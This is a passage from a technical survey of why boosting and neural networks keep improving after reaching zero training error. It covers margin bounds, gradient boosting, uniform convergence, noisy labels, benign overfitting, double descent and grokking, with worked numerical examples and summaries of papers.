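Arc-gv raised the smallest margin on three datasets but had much lower average margins on all of them. AdaBoost had the better margin distribution and a slightly lower test error on four of the five. This agrees with the claim that larger margins go with lower test error, but the effect is weak. On the digits 4 and 9, a fourfold difference in average margin came with a difference of 0.1 points in test error. On three of the datasets, the smallest margins were negative, which means some training examples were still misclassified, so the comparison there does not concern training past zero error.

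A clean test would need base classifiers of fixed complexity that still give arc-gv larger margins than AdaBoost throughout the distribution. Reyzin and Schapire tried other kinds of base classifier but found none that met both conditions. Whenever they held complexity fixed, AdaBoost had larger average margins.

### The smallest margin and the rest of the distribution

In *Boosting in the Limit* (1998), Grove and Schuurmans had already tried another way to separate margin size from base-classifier complexity. They kept the base classifiers that AdaBoost had found and used linear programming to choose the votes that made the smallest margin as large as possible. Test error rose more often than it fell. Deeper trees cannot explain this result, because the base classifiers were the same. They also found that AdaBoost can overfit if it runs for long enough.

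Maximising the smallest margin can make the others smaller. By this criterion, a vote that gives three examples margins of 0.2 each is better than one that gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8, although most people would prefer the second. Reyzin and Schapire cite work by Mason, Bartlett and Golea in which optimising the margins directly did improve performance, so the choice of objective matters.

Breiman's challenge was partly theoretical, because his bound used only the smallest margin and was sharper than the original theorem. Wei Gao and Zhi-Hua Zhou answered this part in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting* (2010). Their bound, the k-th margin bound, covers both earlier results. Let P be ln H × ln n/(n × threshold²), with H possible base classifiers and n training examples. Then, with high probability,

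test error ≤ share below the threshold + c × (P + √(share below the threshold × P))

for some constant c. Suppose that there are a million training examples and a million possible base classifiers. One example has a margin of 0.01 and the rest have margins of at least 0.3. Without the constant, a threshold of 0.01 gives a useless bound of 190%, while a threshold of 0.3 ignores the one outlier and gives about 0.2%. The smallest margin alone is therefore a poor summary of what the theory can use.

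In *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers* (2019), Grønlund and co-workers then showed that the bound cannot be improved much further. They proved that for almost every threshold there are populations and base classifiers for which some vote has a test error close to the bound. These results make the margin theory consistent again, but they do not show that margins determine which algorithm does better on real data.

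### Gradient boosting does better with smaller margins

Modern boosting software usually uses gradient boosting, in which each tree can output any number instead of only +1 or −1. To compute margins, researchers divide each tree's outputs by its largest absolute output and then divide the votes by their total. Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting*, compared AdaBoost with LightGBM, a widely used gradient booster, using trees with the same number of leaves. On one dataset, forest cover, LightGBM's margins fell towards zero during training.

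They ran 200 rounds on each dataset. Each table cell gives AdaBoost's value, then LightGBM's. The last two columns are rough calculations from their results, using the mean margin as the threshold.

| Dataset | Test error | Mean margin | Usual penalty, 1/margin² | Refined penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | 3.31% / 2.91% | 0.170 / 0.028 | 35 / 1,276 | 34 / 32 |
| Boone | 5.89% / 5.52% | 0.311 / 0.082 | 10 / 149 | 9.5 / 8.4 |
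| Higgs | 27.7% / 25.1% | 0.075 / 0.018 | 179 / 3,086 | 177 / 89 |
| Diabetes | 26.8% / 26.0% | 0.148 / 0.142 | 46 / 50 | 44 / 11 |

LightGBM had a smaller mean margin and lower test error than AdaBoost on all four datasets. The earlier reply to Breiman does not explain this result, because LightGBM's trees were at least as deep as AdaBoost's. On the forest data, both algorithms had almost no training error and the penalty in the usual margin bound was about 37 times as large for LightGBM, yet LightGBM made fewer mistakes on new examples.

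The margins shrink because many of the trees' predictions in gradient boosting are close to zero. On the forest data, most were close to zero, and only about one in 5,000 was above 0.95 in absolute value. Suppose the first tree outputs 1 on a positive example and every later tree outputs 0, all with equal votes. The example's score never changes, but its normalised margin after t rounds is 1/t.

Grønlund and colleagues use this observation to refine the bound. The proof of the voting theorem uses a random sample of voters, which can be smaller if the voters' outputs lie close to the output of the full vote. The main part of the refined penalty is the typical squared distance between a voter's output and that of the full vote, divided by the square of the threshold. With AdaBoost's outputs of +1 and −1, this distance is close to 1, so the penalty hardly changes. With LightGBM, the distance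 is much smaller. They also prove that the new bound is never worse than the k-th margin bound, apart from a constant factor.

The refined penalty ranks the two algorithms correctly on all four datasets. But the researchers built it after seeing the failure, and they call the agreement suggestive without claiming that it is the real or only explanation. The experiment refutes any general rule that a vote with larger normalised margins has lower test error. The results are consistent with a weaker rule that also accounts for the size of the trees' outputs.

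### Averaging many interpolating classifiers

A rival explanation is that averaging lowers the test error. Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*, start from random forests, which are bagged trees with random restrictions on the splits each tree can use. A random forest usually fits every training label and still does well on new data, although no step of the algorithm minimises a loss for the forest as a whole.

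They propose that AdaBoost works in the same way. A run of 1,000 rounds is the sum of ten blocks of 100 rounds, and in one of their simulations each block fitted every training label on its own. The blocks make different mistakes on other points, so adding them cancels many of those mistakes. In this account, training past zero training error lowers test error because it adds more classifiers to the sum.

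One simulation had 5,000 training points in 20 dimensions. A random fifth were labelled −1 and the rest +1, so the best rule was to always predict +1. AdaBoost with trees of up to 256 leaves disagreed with this rule on 14.3% of new points after nine rounds, 1.75% after 100 rounds and 0.08% after 1,000. To fit the training data, the classifier had to predict −1 at the points labelled −1, but the regions around those points where it did so kept shrinking.

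In a second simulation, with 400 points and a real pattern to learn, AdaBoost fitted the training set after ten rounds. Averaged over 200 repetitions, its disagreement with the best rule fell from 19% at that point to 15% after 100 rounds. Wyner and colleagues also measured the correlation between the blocks' mistakes, which averaged 0.49 for AdaBoost, 0.81 for groups of trees from a random forest and 0.92 for groups of bagged trees. Averaging removes more mistakes when they are less alike, which could explain why boosting usually beats bagging.

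Wyner and colleagues also cite evidence that a falling surrogate loss does not explain boosting's success. A variant called Beta-Boost, which keeps the exponential loss constant throughout training, did about as well as AdaBoost on simulated data. Freund and co-workers tested two other variants, one that minimised the exponential loss much faster than AdaBoost and one that did so much more slowly, and both did worse than AdaBoost.

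Margins would grow even if averaging alone lowered test error. The normalised margin of the combined vote on an example is the weighted average of the blocks' margins on it. Suppose one block gives two training examples margins of 0.1 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.1. With equal weight, the two blocks together give both examples a margin of 0.3, so the smallest margin triples. Averaging could therefore raise margins and lower test error without either change causing the other.

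The averaging explanation has gaps too. Wyner and colleagues call it a conjecture, and they did not compare margins with test error in these simulations. Fitting every label and averaging are not enough for low test error, as Schapire and colleagues showed with a vote that only memorises its training set. The individual classifiers must also be mostly correct on points away from the training data, which seems to require large trees. In the second simulation, boosted stumps began to overfit after about 25 rounds and disagreed with the best rule on 14.1% of new points after 250, while large trees did not overfit and disagreed on 11.6%.

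Evidence that AdaBoost does better with large trees also weakens Reyzin and Schapire's reply to Breiman, which requires deeper trees to do worse at a given margin. On 5,404 recordings of spoken vowels, Wyner and colleagues found that AdaBoost's test error steadily decreased as they allowed deeper trees. Both can be true if deeper trees also produce much larger margins, but then we cannot predict which algorithm will do better from tree depth alone.

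### Margins as predictors of a network's test error

Researchers have looked for a quantity, computed from the training set alone, that predicts the gap between a neural network's test and training error. Once training error is zero, this gap is the test error. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) estimated how far training images lay from the decision boundary in the input and in the hidden layers. A simple regression on summaries of these distances predicted the gap well for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

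A broader comparison was less favourable to margin-based bounds. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with different settings and tested over 40 measures. Measures based on the product of the layers' spectral norms, including versions divided by the margin, tended to rank the networks in the wrong order. Some measures of flatness did much better. The difference between the two studies suggests that dividing one margin by a crude measure of the network's size loses information contained in the distribution of distances to the boundary.

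Even a good predictor of this kind provides little evidence about cause. Both studies compare different trained networks, but the question is why one network's test error can keep falling as training continues. In one training run, the normalised margin of Lyu and Li's MNIST network grew twentyfold without any fall in test error.

### When a guarantee has to cover too much

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that better constants cannot fix many generalization bounds. These bounds rely on uniform convergence, a guarantee that training error and test error are close for every classifier in some set at once. Nagarajan and Kolter show that this guarantee can fail even if the set contains only the classifiers that gradient descent typically finds.

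A version of their example has 1,000 training examples. Each input has one informative feature, equal to its label times 0.0224, and a million noise features. The noise features are random, have nothing to do with the label, and are as likely to be positive as negative. Their squares add up to about 1. One step of gradient descent from zero makes the weights proportional to the sum of label × features over the training set. Up to that factor, the margins are as follows, each within a few hundredths:

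| Examples | From the informative feature | From the noise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| New examples | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Training set with all the noise reversed | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The classifier gets every training example right and almost never errs on new ones. But it gets every example wrong in the reversed set, which was just as likely to be drawn as the real training set. A guarantee that covers all typical training sets and all the classifiers they lead to must also cover this classifier paired with the reversed set. The classifier's error on that set is nearly 100 points higher than its error on new examples, so the guarantee must allow a gap that large, which makes it uninformative.

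The training error is too high on the reversed set, so the argument might not, in principle, apply to a guarantee that only limits how far test error can exceed training error. However, the usual proofs limit the difference in both directions. The margin bound for linear classifiers is also loose on this example. The normalised training margin is about 0.039, so (R/γ)²/n is about 0.67 before constants and logarithms, although the classifier's true error is practically zero. Stability arguments do not rely on uniform convergence, but Schliserman and Koren's bound is no better here. The informative feature alone separates the population with a margin of 0.0224, which makes 1/(γ²n) equal to 2.

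Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in a ReLU network that they trained to distinguish two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space. Their argument implies that a margin bound may be unable to prove that larger margins lower test error, but it leaves open whether they do.

### Networks trained with squared loss

Unlike cross-entropy, squared loss stops increasing the margins once the network fits the training labels exactly. If low test error required margins and weights to grow without limit, networks trained with squared loss should do clearly worse than those trained with cross-entropy.

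Hu, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers* that, in large-scale experiments by Hui and Belkin (2020), squared loss tended to do better on language tasks and cross-entropy was usually slightly better on images. Hu and colleagues ran their own comparison on images, training each network five times. Because plain squared loss struggles when there are many classes, they used one target vector per class, with the vectors spread at equal angles as in neural collapse.

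| Data and network | Test error, cross-entropy | Test error, squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 4.85% | 4.96% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 6.06% | 4.98% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 20.18% | 21.09% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 22.11% | 20.35% |

On each dataset, each loss did better with one of the two kinds of architecture, and the largest difference between the losses was 1.8 points. The squared loss also gave more trustworthy probabilities. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.0 point, compared with 2.8 for cross-entropy.

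This does not show that margins are irrelevant, because squared loss produces margins too. Hu and colleagues proved that if the classes in the population lie a fixed distance apart, a very wide network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on the squared loss, has a decision boundary at least a constant distance from every possible input. The proof assumes that the network is wide enough to behave almost like a linear model in its weights. The table gives only the errors at the end of training, so it does not show whether test error was still falling after training error reached zero.

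In one comparison, two networks with nearly equal test error on unaltered images seemed to differ in their distance from the boundary. Hu and colleagues searched for small changes to the test images that would make a network change its label. With a standard attack and the smallest changes they allowed, the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 classified 30.5% of the images correctly after training with squared loss and 8.8% after training with cross-entropy. Against a stronger combination of attacks, the figures were 4.1% and 2.7%. Much of the apparent advantage of squared loss may therefore reflect the difficulty of finding such changes for networks trained with it, and not a greater distance from the boundary.

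## Noisy labels: when further training raises test error

Shamir's guarantees for continued training, and Schliserman and Koren's, assume that some linear classifier labels the whole population correctly. This assumption often fails for real data, because people mislabel examples or the inputs do not determine the label. A classifier with zero training error on such data has fitted the noise along with the pattern, and a wide margin on a wrong label is no advantage.

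### One wrong label

Suppose the true rule is that an input is positive when its first feature is positive. A training set has five positive examples at (1, 0), five negative ones at (−1, 0), and an eleventh example at (0.5, 1) that someone labelled negative by mistake. A linear classifier can fit all eleven labels only by giving the second feature a negative weight, although that feature is irrelevant to the true class. The table shows gradient descent on the logistic loss, starting from zero weights and taking small steps. The last column assumes that new inputs are spread evenly over all directions and labelled correctly.

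| Stage | Weight direction | Training mistakes | Smallest normalised margin | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | (1, −0.11) | 1 | −0.39 | 3% |
| Training error reaches zero | (1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 15% |
| Limit | (1, −1.5) | 0 | 0.55 | 31% |

After training error reaches zero, the smallest normalised margin keeps growing, as the max-margin theorem requires, and the test error doubles.

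The wrong label has this much influence because its loss falls more slowly than the others. Late in training, the loss on the mislabelled example is 8.6 times the loss on each correct one, so it influences the weight updates almost as much as the other ten examples combined. Increasing the number of correct examples at the same two points would not help, because with a thousand of them the ratio would be 857 and the limit would be the same.

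### Early stopping in a noisy linear model

In their work on early stopping, Wu and colleagues study this problem with normally distributed features. The probability of a positive label is 1/(1 + exp(−s)), where the true score s is a linear function of the features. At a true score of 1, for example, 27% of the labels are negative. The true score varies only by a limited amount, so even the best classifier makes many mistakes. There are at least as many features as training examples, so some linear classifier always fits every training label.

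Their simulation has 2,000 features and 1,000 examples. The kth feature has variance 1/k². The first 100 features have a true weight of 1 and the others have a true weight of 0. The best possible classifier has an error of about 29%, so about 290 of the 1,000 training labels are the less likely ones for their inputs. At a well-chosen stopping time, the population loss and error both came close to their lowest possible values. Both rose again as gradient descent began to fit every label.

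The proof that early stopping works compares the trained weights w after t steps with any fixed weight vector u. If the steps are small enough,

(distance from w to u)² / (2 × step size × t) + loss of w ≤ loss of u + (length of u)² / (2 × step size × t)

where both losses are training losses. Let u contain the k most important components of the true weights, and stop as soon as the training loss falls to the loss of u. One step earlier, the loss of w was still at least as high as the loss of u, so the inequality forces the distance from w to u to be at most the length of u. The weights are then at most twice as long as u. Short weight vectors can't fit many accidents of the training set, so the loss on new data stays close to the training loss. Apart from constants and logarithms, the excess loss is at most

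√(total feature variance × (length of u)² / n) + variance of the part of the true score that u omits

In the simulation's setting, the two terms are 0.13 and 0.09 for k = 10, and 0.41 and 0 for k = 100. With more examples, one can include more components and make both terms small. Wu and colleagues conclude that the excess loss of early-stopped gradient descent goes to zero on every problem of this kind as the number of examples grows. By the square-root guarantee described earlier, the excess error then goes to zero too, and the predicted probabilities approach the true ones.

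This guarantee assumes a perfectly chosen stopping time, which depends on the true weights, and these are unknown in practice. It is closely related to a guarantee for training with a penalty on large weights. Wu and colleagues show that the weights after t steps of gradient descent differ in direction by at most 45 degrees from the weights that minimise the loss with a penalty of strength 1/(step size × t). Training for longer therefore resembles weakening the penalty.

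### What goes wrong at the limit

Without early stopping, the scores and the population loss grow without limit. At an input where 70% of labels are positive, the predicted probability approaches 100%, so a calibration error remains even with unlimited data. This error occurs no matter how good the final direction is, but rescaling the scores after training can remove much of it.

Rescaling can't reduce the error, however, and Wu and colleagues prove that the error can also get worse. In their problems, the true score depends on only a few features, and the number of features is proportional to n log n, where n is the number of examples. With high probability, every linear classifier that fits all the training labels then has an excess error of at least a constant times 1/√(log n). To halve this lower bound, n must be raised to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.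 With early stopping, the excess loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, apart from logarithms, if the other quantities in the bound stay fixed. The upper bound on the excess error then halves with sixteen times as many examples.

A rough calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose we add to the true weights small weights on d irrelevant features of variance 1, just large enough to reverse the scores of the training examples with unlikely labels. The squared length of the added weights must be roughly proportional to n/d. On a new input, these weights add random noise with variance equal to that squared length. If d is proportional to n log n, the variance shrinks only like 1/log n. The noise mostly changes predictions at inputs where the two labels are almost equally likely, so the calculation suggests an excess error closer to 1/log n than to 1/√(log n). At either rate, the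 number of examples has to grow exponentially as the target excess error shrinks.

The theorem applies to every interpolating classifier, however large its margin. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the max-margin separator does even worse on some of these problems, with an excess error that never falls below some constant. The theorem contains an unspecified constant, so it does not give a numerical value for any particular dataset. It also requires more features than their simulation had, since n log n is already about 6,900 for 1,000 examples. The simulation is therefore separate evidence for the same conclusion.

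### When fitting the noise does little harm

The rough calculation also suggests that fitting wrong labels should matter less when there are many more irrelevant features per example. Statisticians call it benign overfitting when a classifier fits noisy labels and still does well on new data. Chatterji and Long (2020), in *Finite-sample analysis of interpolating linear classifiers in the overparameterized regime*, proved that the max-margin separator can do this. In their model, the features of the two classes are centred on opposite points, μ and −μ. A small share of the labels is wrong, and an adversary may choose which ones. If the number of features p is at least a large constant times n² log n, and a few other conditions hold, then with high probability

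test error ≤ share of wrong labels + exp(−c × (length of μ)⁴ / p)

for some constant c. The test labels are noisy too, so an error close to the share of wrong labels is about as good as one can expect.

With so many features, any two training examples are almost perpendicular, so a step that lowers the loss on one example hardly affects the others. Chatterji and Long prove that, during training, no example's loss exceeds another's by more than a constant factor. A small minority of wrong labels therefore can't dominate the gradient as the single wrong label did in the two-feature example. The classifier fits each mislabelled example mainly through irrelevant features, which have little effect on new inputs.

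A classifier can have low test error even when the direction of its weights is far from ideal. Chatterji and Long illustrate this with 100 experts who each give the right answer 75% of the time, independently of one another. A majority vote is over 95% accurate even if the votes of 25 experts are reversed. Reversing those votes turns the weight vector by 60 degrees. If the inputs were spread evenly in all directions, a turn of 60 degrees would change a third of the predicted labels. Here it changes very few, because for almost every input a large majority of the features, which are the experts' votes, point to the right class.

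In their simulations, Chatterji and Long used 100 training examples and between 100 and 3,000 features, and averaged over 500 random training sets. In the first simulation, 5% of the labels were wrong, and 100 of the features each matched the correct label 70% of the time. Training error was zero in every run. As they added irrelevant features, test error fell at first and then rose, because the irrelevant features eventually outweighed the relevant ones. The theorem requires far more features, since n² log n is about 46,000 for 100 examples, so the separator can perform well with fewer features than the proof covers.

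These results are compatible with those of Wu and colleagues. Chatterji and Long assume far more features per example, and classes so far apart that, wrong labels aside, almost every input's class is predictable. In Wu and colleagues' model, many inputs could plausibly belong to either class. Chatterji and Long also show only that the classifier at the end of training is good, not that it is better than one from an earlier stopping point.

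### Low classification error with a high squared error

Fitting noisy labels can also make a classifier's scores inaccurate while the labels it predicts stay mostly correct. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues, 2021) studies normally distributed features and a true score that depends on only one of them. One task is to predict the true score, and the other is to predict its sign after training on labels that may be wrong with some probability below one half. For each task, the paper uses the shortest weight vector that fits the training data exactly, which is the solution gradient descent on the squared loss reaches from zero weights.

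Two quantities determine the result. The survival is the share of the true feature's weight that the fitted classifier keeps. The contamination is the typical size of the random contribution from all the other features on a new input. If the true score has variance 1,

squared error = (1 − survival)² + contamination²

classification error = ½ − arctan(survival/contamination)/π

Both formulas describe the gap from the correct answer without label noise. The squared error is small only if the survival is close to 1, but the classification error depends only on the ratio.

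| Survival | Contamination | Squared error | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 3.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 3.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 35% |

Always predicting zero has a squared error of 1, so the second row is a poor predictor of the score and a good classifier.

Contamination can be this low because many small errors partly cancel. Suppose the fitted classifier keeps a tenth of the weight on the true feature and splits the rest evenly among features that happen to match it on the training set. With 90 such features, each gets a weight of 0.01, and their independent contributions on new inputs typically add up to about 0.095. With 9,000, each gets 0.0001, and the total is about 0.0095. Wrong labels multiply the survival by a fixed factor, 0.8 if 10% of labels are wrong, which does not matter if the contamination is small enough.

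Muthukumar and colleagues identify when each case occurs as the number of examples n grows. In one of their settings, there are n^1.5 features, and about √n of them, including the true one, have a higher variance than the rest. A parameter q between 0 and 1 sets the size of this gap, and a smaller q means a larger gap. If q is below 0.5, the classification error and the squared error both go to zero. Between 0.5 and 0.75, the classification error still goes to zero, but the squared error approaches that of always predicting zero. Above 0.75, the classifier does no better than random guessing. The classification error is for a predictor fitted to binary labels, while the squared error is for a separate predictor fitted to real-valued scores.

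The paper also shows that with enough features, every training example becomes a support vector. The max-margin separator is then the shortest weight vector that fits the labels exactly, so gradient descent on the logistic loss and on the squared loss converge to the same direction. This allowed a simple test of the margin explanation, using 32 training examples and an increasing number of features in two models. The normalised margin grew in both, but test error rose in the model where all features had equal variance and fell in the one where every feature was a noisy copy of the true signal. The standard margin bound on test error stayed above 100% in both, because the length of the inputs grew as fast as the margin.

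### Image networks that fit random labels

Neural networks provide evidence for both views. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* reports results for five architectures, each with about 2.7 million weights, trained with cross-entropy to tell cats from dogs on CIFAR-10 using five random seeds. A fifth of the 6,144 training images (1,228) were photographs of cars with random labels, while the test set contained only correctly labelled cats and dogs. After the networks had fit every car's random label, the test error stayed roughly constant while the loss kept falling. Training ended at epoch 2,000 for four architectures and epoch 1,000 for the fifth.

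The plateau shows that the extra training was harmless but gained almost nothing. It is weaker evidence about margins, because the researchers inferred that the margins were growing from the falling loss, and without a penalty on large weights, the loss can fall just because the weights grow. The step size had also fallen to 1% of its peak by epoch 400 and stayed there, so the networks may have changed very little.

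A second set of runs used the squared loss and a constant step size for 1,500 epochs, with networks of about 1, 10 and 100 trainable weights per training image. Test error rose as two-layer networks and networks with fixed random features fitted the randomly labeled cars. The larger, deeper networks reached their lowest test error after fitting every random label. The results were similar when the researchers randomly labeled some of the cats and dogs instead, although a few architectures still got somewhat worse late in training.

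They then solved a simpler case exactly. A kernel method scores a new input by measuring its similarity to every training example and summing these similarities with learned weights. In their model, the similarity has two parts. The linear part relates new inputs to training examples and captures the true rule. The other part matters only when an example is compared with itself, so it can fit a random label with almost no effect on predictions for new inputs, like the irrelevant features in Chatterji and Long's model.

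With the squared loss, the effect of further training depends on the ratio of the strength of the kernel's linear part to the strength of its other part. Test error falls all the way to interpolation if this ratio is at or below a threshold, and eventually rises if it is above. The threshold depends only on the share of random labels. It is 1.03 for a share of 10%, 0.83 for 20% and 0.44 for 50%, so noisier data need relatively more capacity to memorise single examples for test error to keep falling. If the ratio is exactly at the threshold, the interpolating classifier has a lower test error than any kernel in the family at any stopping time. Missing the best stopping time can also raise test error only slightly. For one kernel above its threshold, perfect stopping improved test error by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

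This proves that the best classifier can be one that fits random labels, but the proof covers fixed features and the squared loss. It leaves open how deep networks might reach a similarly favourable division of labour.

### Test error that rises and then falls again

Noisy labels can also make test error rise and then fall again. *Deep Double Descent* (2019), a Windows on Theory blog post summarizing research by Preetum Nakkiran and co-workers, describes ResNet-18 networks of different widths trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak around the point where the networks were just wide enough to fit the training set, and then fell again.

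The peak has a simple explanation in linear regression. Suppose the true weights are (1, 1) and there are two training examples. The first has features (−1, 3) and a noisy target of 3 instead of 2, and the second has features (0, 1) and a noisy target of 0 instead of 1. Only the weights (−3, 0) fit both targets, and they are far from the true ones. With more weights than examples, many solutions fit, and gradient descent from zero weights converges to the one with the smallest norm, which is usually less extreme.

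Nakkiran and co-workers found the same pattern when they trained one large network for longer, and called it epoch-wise double descent. Test error falls, rises as the network comes close to fitting the noisy training set, and falls again if training continues for long enough. They explain both patterns by the largest number of training examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. Training for more epochs or using a wider network raises this number, and test error peaks when it is close to the size of the training set. The effect is much stronger with 10% to 20% wrong labels than with clean ones. Networks too small to fit their training set do not show the second fall.

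This second fall is the kind of late gain the margin explanation is supposed to account for. Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, two AI safety researchers, debated what could cause it in online posts in December 2019. Hubinger's explanation was that when a network can only just fit the training set, very few solutions are available. Later in training, more solutions are within reach, and the algorithm's implicit bias can lead to a better one.

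Shah accepted that this might explain the effect of width but found it implausible as an explanation for the effect of training time, because gradient descent would first have to memorise the noise in one way and then switch to a better way. Anything that favours good solutions, such as a penalty on large weights, acts from the first step, so it is unclear why it would help only after the training error reaches zero.

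Shah gave two reasons to doubt that the loss overwhelms the penalty early in training. First, a network can avoid very high losses early on by assigning each class a probability equal to its overall frequency, which gives a loss of 2.3 for ten equally common classes. Second, suppose we train a network with cross-entropy alone until it fits the training set, and then apply only the penalty. Each step of this second phase multiplies all the weights by the same number, slightly below 1. As explained earlier, this rescaling doesn't change any predicted label in a ReLU network without bias terms, so this procedure can't produce a second fall in test error, although it could change test loss.

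### Does the gradient of the loss answer Shah?

Shah's argument is correct for the procedure he describes, but ordinary training never switches off the loss, whose gradient changes the direction of the weights as well as their length. A penalty on large weights can strengthen this effect. To illustrate, we can use the two positive examples at (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) from the section on linear classifiers, with the exponential loss and a step size of 1.

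| Weights before the step | Margins | Weights after the step | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 2 and 6 | (4.07, 0.20) | 2.9° |
| (2, 0) | 1 and 3 | (2.26, 0.58) | 14.3° |

Halving the weights doesn't change any predicted label, but the next step of gradient descent then turns the boundary five times as far. The penalty shrinks the weights, so it can affect the test error late in training even in a homogeneous network, as long as the loss still has a nonzero gradient. Lyu and Li's theorem shows that the gradient can also change the direction of the weights in such networks without a penalty.

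This removes the impossibility but doesn't explain the second fall, because test error can rise or fall as the direction turns. In the example with one wrong label, continued training raised the test error from 15% to 31%. Suppose the mislabelled example is at (0.5, 5) instead of (0.5, 1). Its large second feature gives it a strong influence on the first step, which already fits all eleven labels, with the direction (1, −0.53) and a test error of 15%. Its loss then shrinks quickly, and the ten correct examples dominate the later updates. The direction approaches (1, −0.3), and the test error falls to 9%. Both runs maximise the margin with one wrong label, and the position of that example determines whether this lowers the test error.

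Shah's question about timing therefore remains unanswered. One would have to show that fitting the last wrong labels typically pushes a network's boundary further than necessary, and that later steps move it back. The example at (0.5, 5) shows that such a recovery is possible, but a linear classifier with two features is poor evidence about how often deep networks behave this way.

Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2019) defended the importance of double descent in *Inductive biases stick around*. A commenter called samsamoa objected that the effect appears only if one trains far longer than necessary, and disappears if one stops when validation performance stops improving. Hubinger agreed that early stopping would probably remove the peak, but thought that double descent still showed why larger networks generalise better.

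The second fall in test error is a reason to train longer only if it goes below the first minimum. Checking this requires a full run with a validation set, because stopping at the first lasting rise in validation error would end the run before the second fall begins.

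## Large, late gains: grokking and training on a single example

Most late gains in the image experiments were a few percentage points or less. In grokking, a network's test accuracy climbs from chance to nearly 100% long after the network has fitted every training label. In a milder version of the same effect, a language model trained by reinforcement learning on a single maths problem improved its test scores by up to ten points after it had learned to solve that problem. Growing margins can explain some cases of grokking, but no margin theorem covers the single-problem case.

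### Division modulo 97

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to fill in tables of arithmetic with remainders. In division modulo 97, the input is a pair of numbers, a and b, and the correct output is the number c for which b × c leaves the same remainder as a when divided by 97. Each number is represented by an arbitrary symbol, which gives the network no information about size or order. The network was trained on half of the 9,312 possible equations and tested on the other half.

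The network got nearly all its training equations right within 1,000 steps. After 100,000 steps it still showed almost no sign of having learned the rule, and its test accuracy approached 100% only after about a million steps. The test loss rose between roughly step 100 and step 100,000, then fell again.

The delay grows as the training set shrinks. Power and colleagues trained on 25% to 30% of another table, which combines reorderings of five objects. In that range, each percentage point less data lengthened the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40% to 50%. Going from 30% to 25% therefore multiplies the time by between five and eight, although the time to fit the training set hardly changes. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network only memorised its training data, even with 95% of the table to train on.

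Weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed to generalize, compared with most of the other changes tried. It is not essential for grokking, though, because the division run used Adam without it. Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic and neural networks. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes.

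### A late move to a larger margin

Liu and colleagues explained grokking by the length of the weight vector. They argued that test loss is low only in a middle range of lengths, and that a network that starts outside this range takes a long time to reach it. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) point out a problem with this explanation in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*. Rescaling the weights of a homogeneous network doesn't change any predicted label, so the same classifiers are available at every length, and length can affect test error only through its effect on training.

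Their own explanation starts with weights α times the usual size and a small weight decay of strength λ. Suppose the network has two layers and α is 100. Its scores are then 10,000 (100²) times as sensitive to the direction of the weights as at the usual size. Changing that direction by about a thousandth moves the scores by about ten, enough to fit every training label. The features barely change, so the network behaves like a linear classifier on fixed features and approaches the max-margin separator for those features.

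Meanwhile, weight decay shrinks the weights like exp(−λt). After a time of (log α)/λ, the weights are back to their usual scale, and fitting the labels requires a much larger change of direction, which also changes the features. Lyu and colleagues prove that the weights then approach a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for maximizing the whole network's margin. The switch is sharp for large α. The network is still the fixed-feature classifier slightly before (log α)/λ and has come close to the new solution by slightly after it.

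Their experiment on addition modulo 97 agrees with this. A two-layer ReLU network fitted its training labels after about a million steps, and its test accuracy jumped to 100% at around ten million. With their settings, weight decay alone takes five million steps to shrink a weight to 37% of its size, which is the same order of magnitude as the delay. Larger starting weights or weaker decay postponed the jump. The theorem doesn't cover this network or Power and colleagues' transformers, because it requires a network to be smooth, which rules out ReLU, and homogeneous, which rules out softmax attention.

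The same mechanism can also turn a good classifier into a bad one. Lyu and colleagues showed this in a model from Moroshko and colleagues, where training first approaches the Euclidean max-margin separator and later favours a large margin relative to the sum of the weights' absolute values.

| Labels depend on | Training examples | Test accuracy early | Test accuracy late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 100,000 features | 256 | poor | 100% |
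| a rule with a wide Euclidean margin | 32 | 100% | nearly 50% |

In the first case, standard bounds require about 300,000 examples for the early solution and about 100 for the late one, ignoring constants. In the second, the early solution already suits the data, and test accuracy collapses later in training. Lyu and colleagues call this "misgrokking". Late training increases the same kind of margin in both cases, so a larger margin helps only if it is measured in a way that suits the problem.

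For modular addition, there is some reason to expect that a larger margin favors a solution that generalizes. A network can add modulo 97 by placing the numbers around a circle and adding their angles, and Power and colleagues found circular arrangements in the output layers of their trained networks. Morwani and colleagues proved that, for one kind of two-layer network trained on the complete addition table, the classifier with the largest margin is built from such circular patterns. Their proof does not cover grokking, where the network trains on only part of the table.

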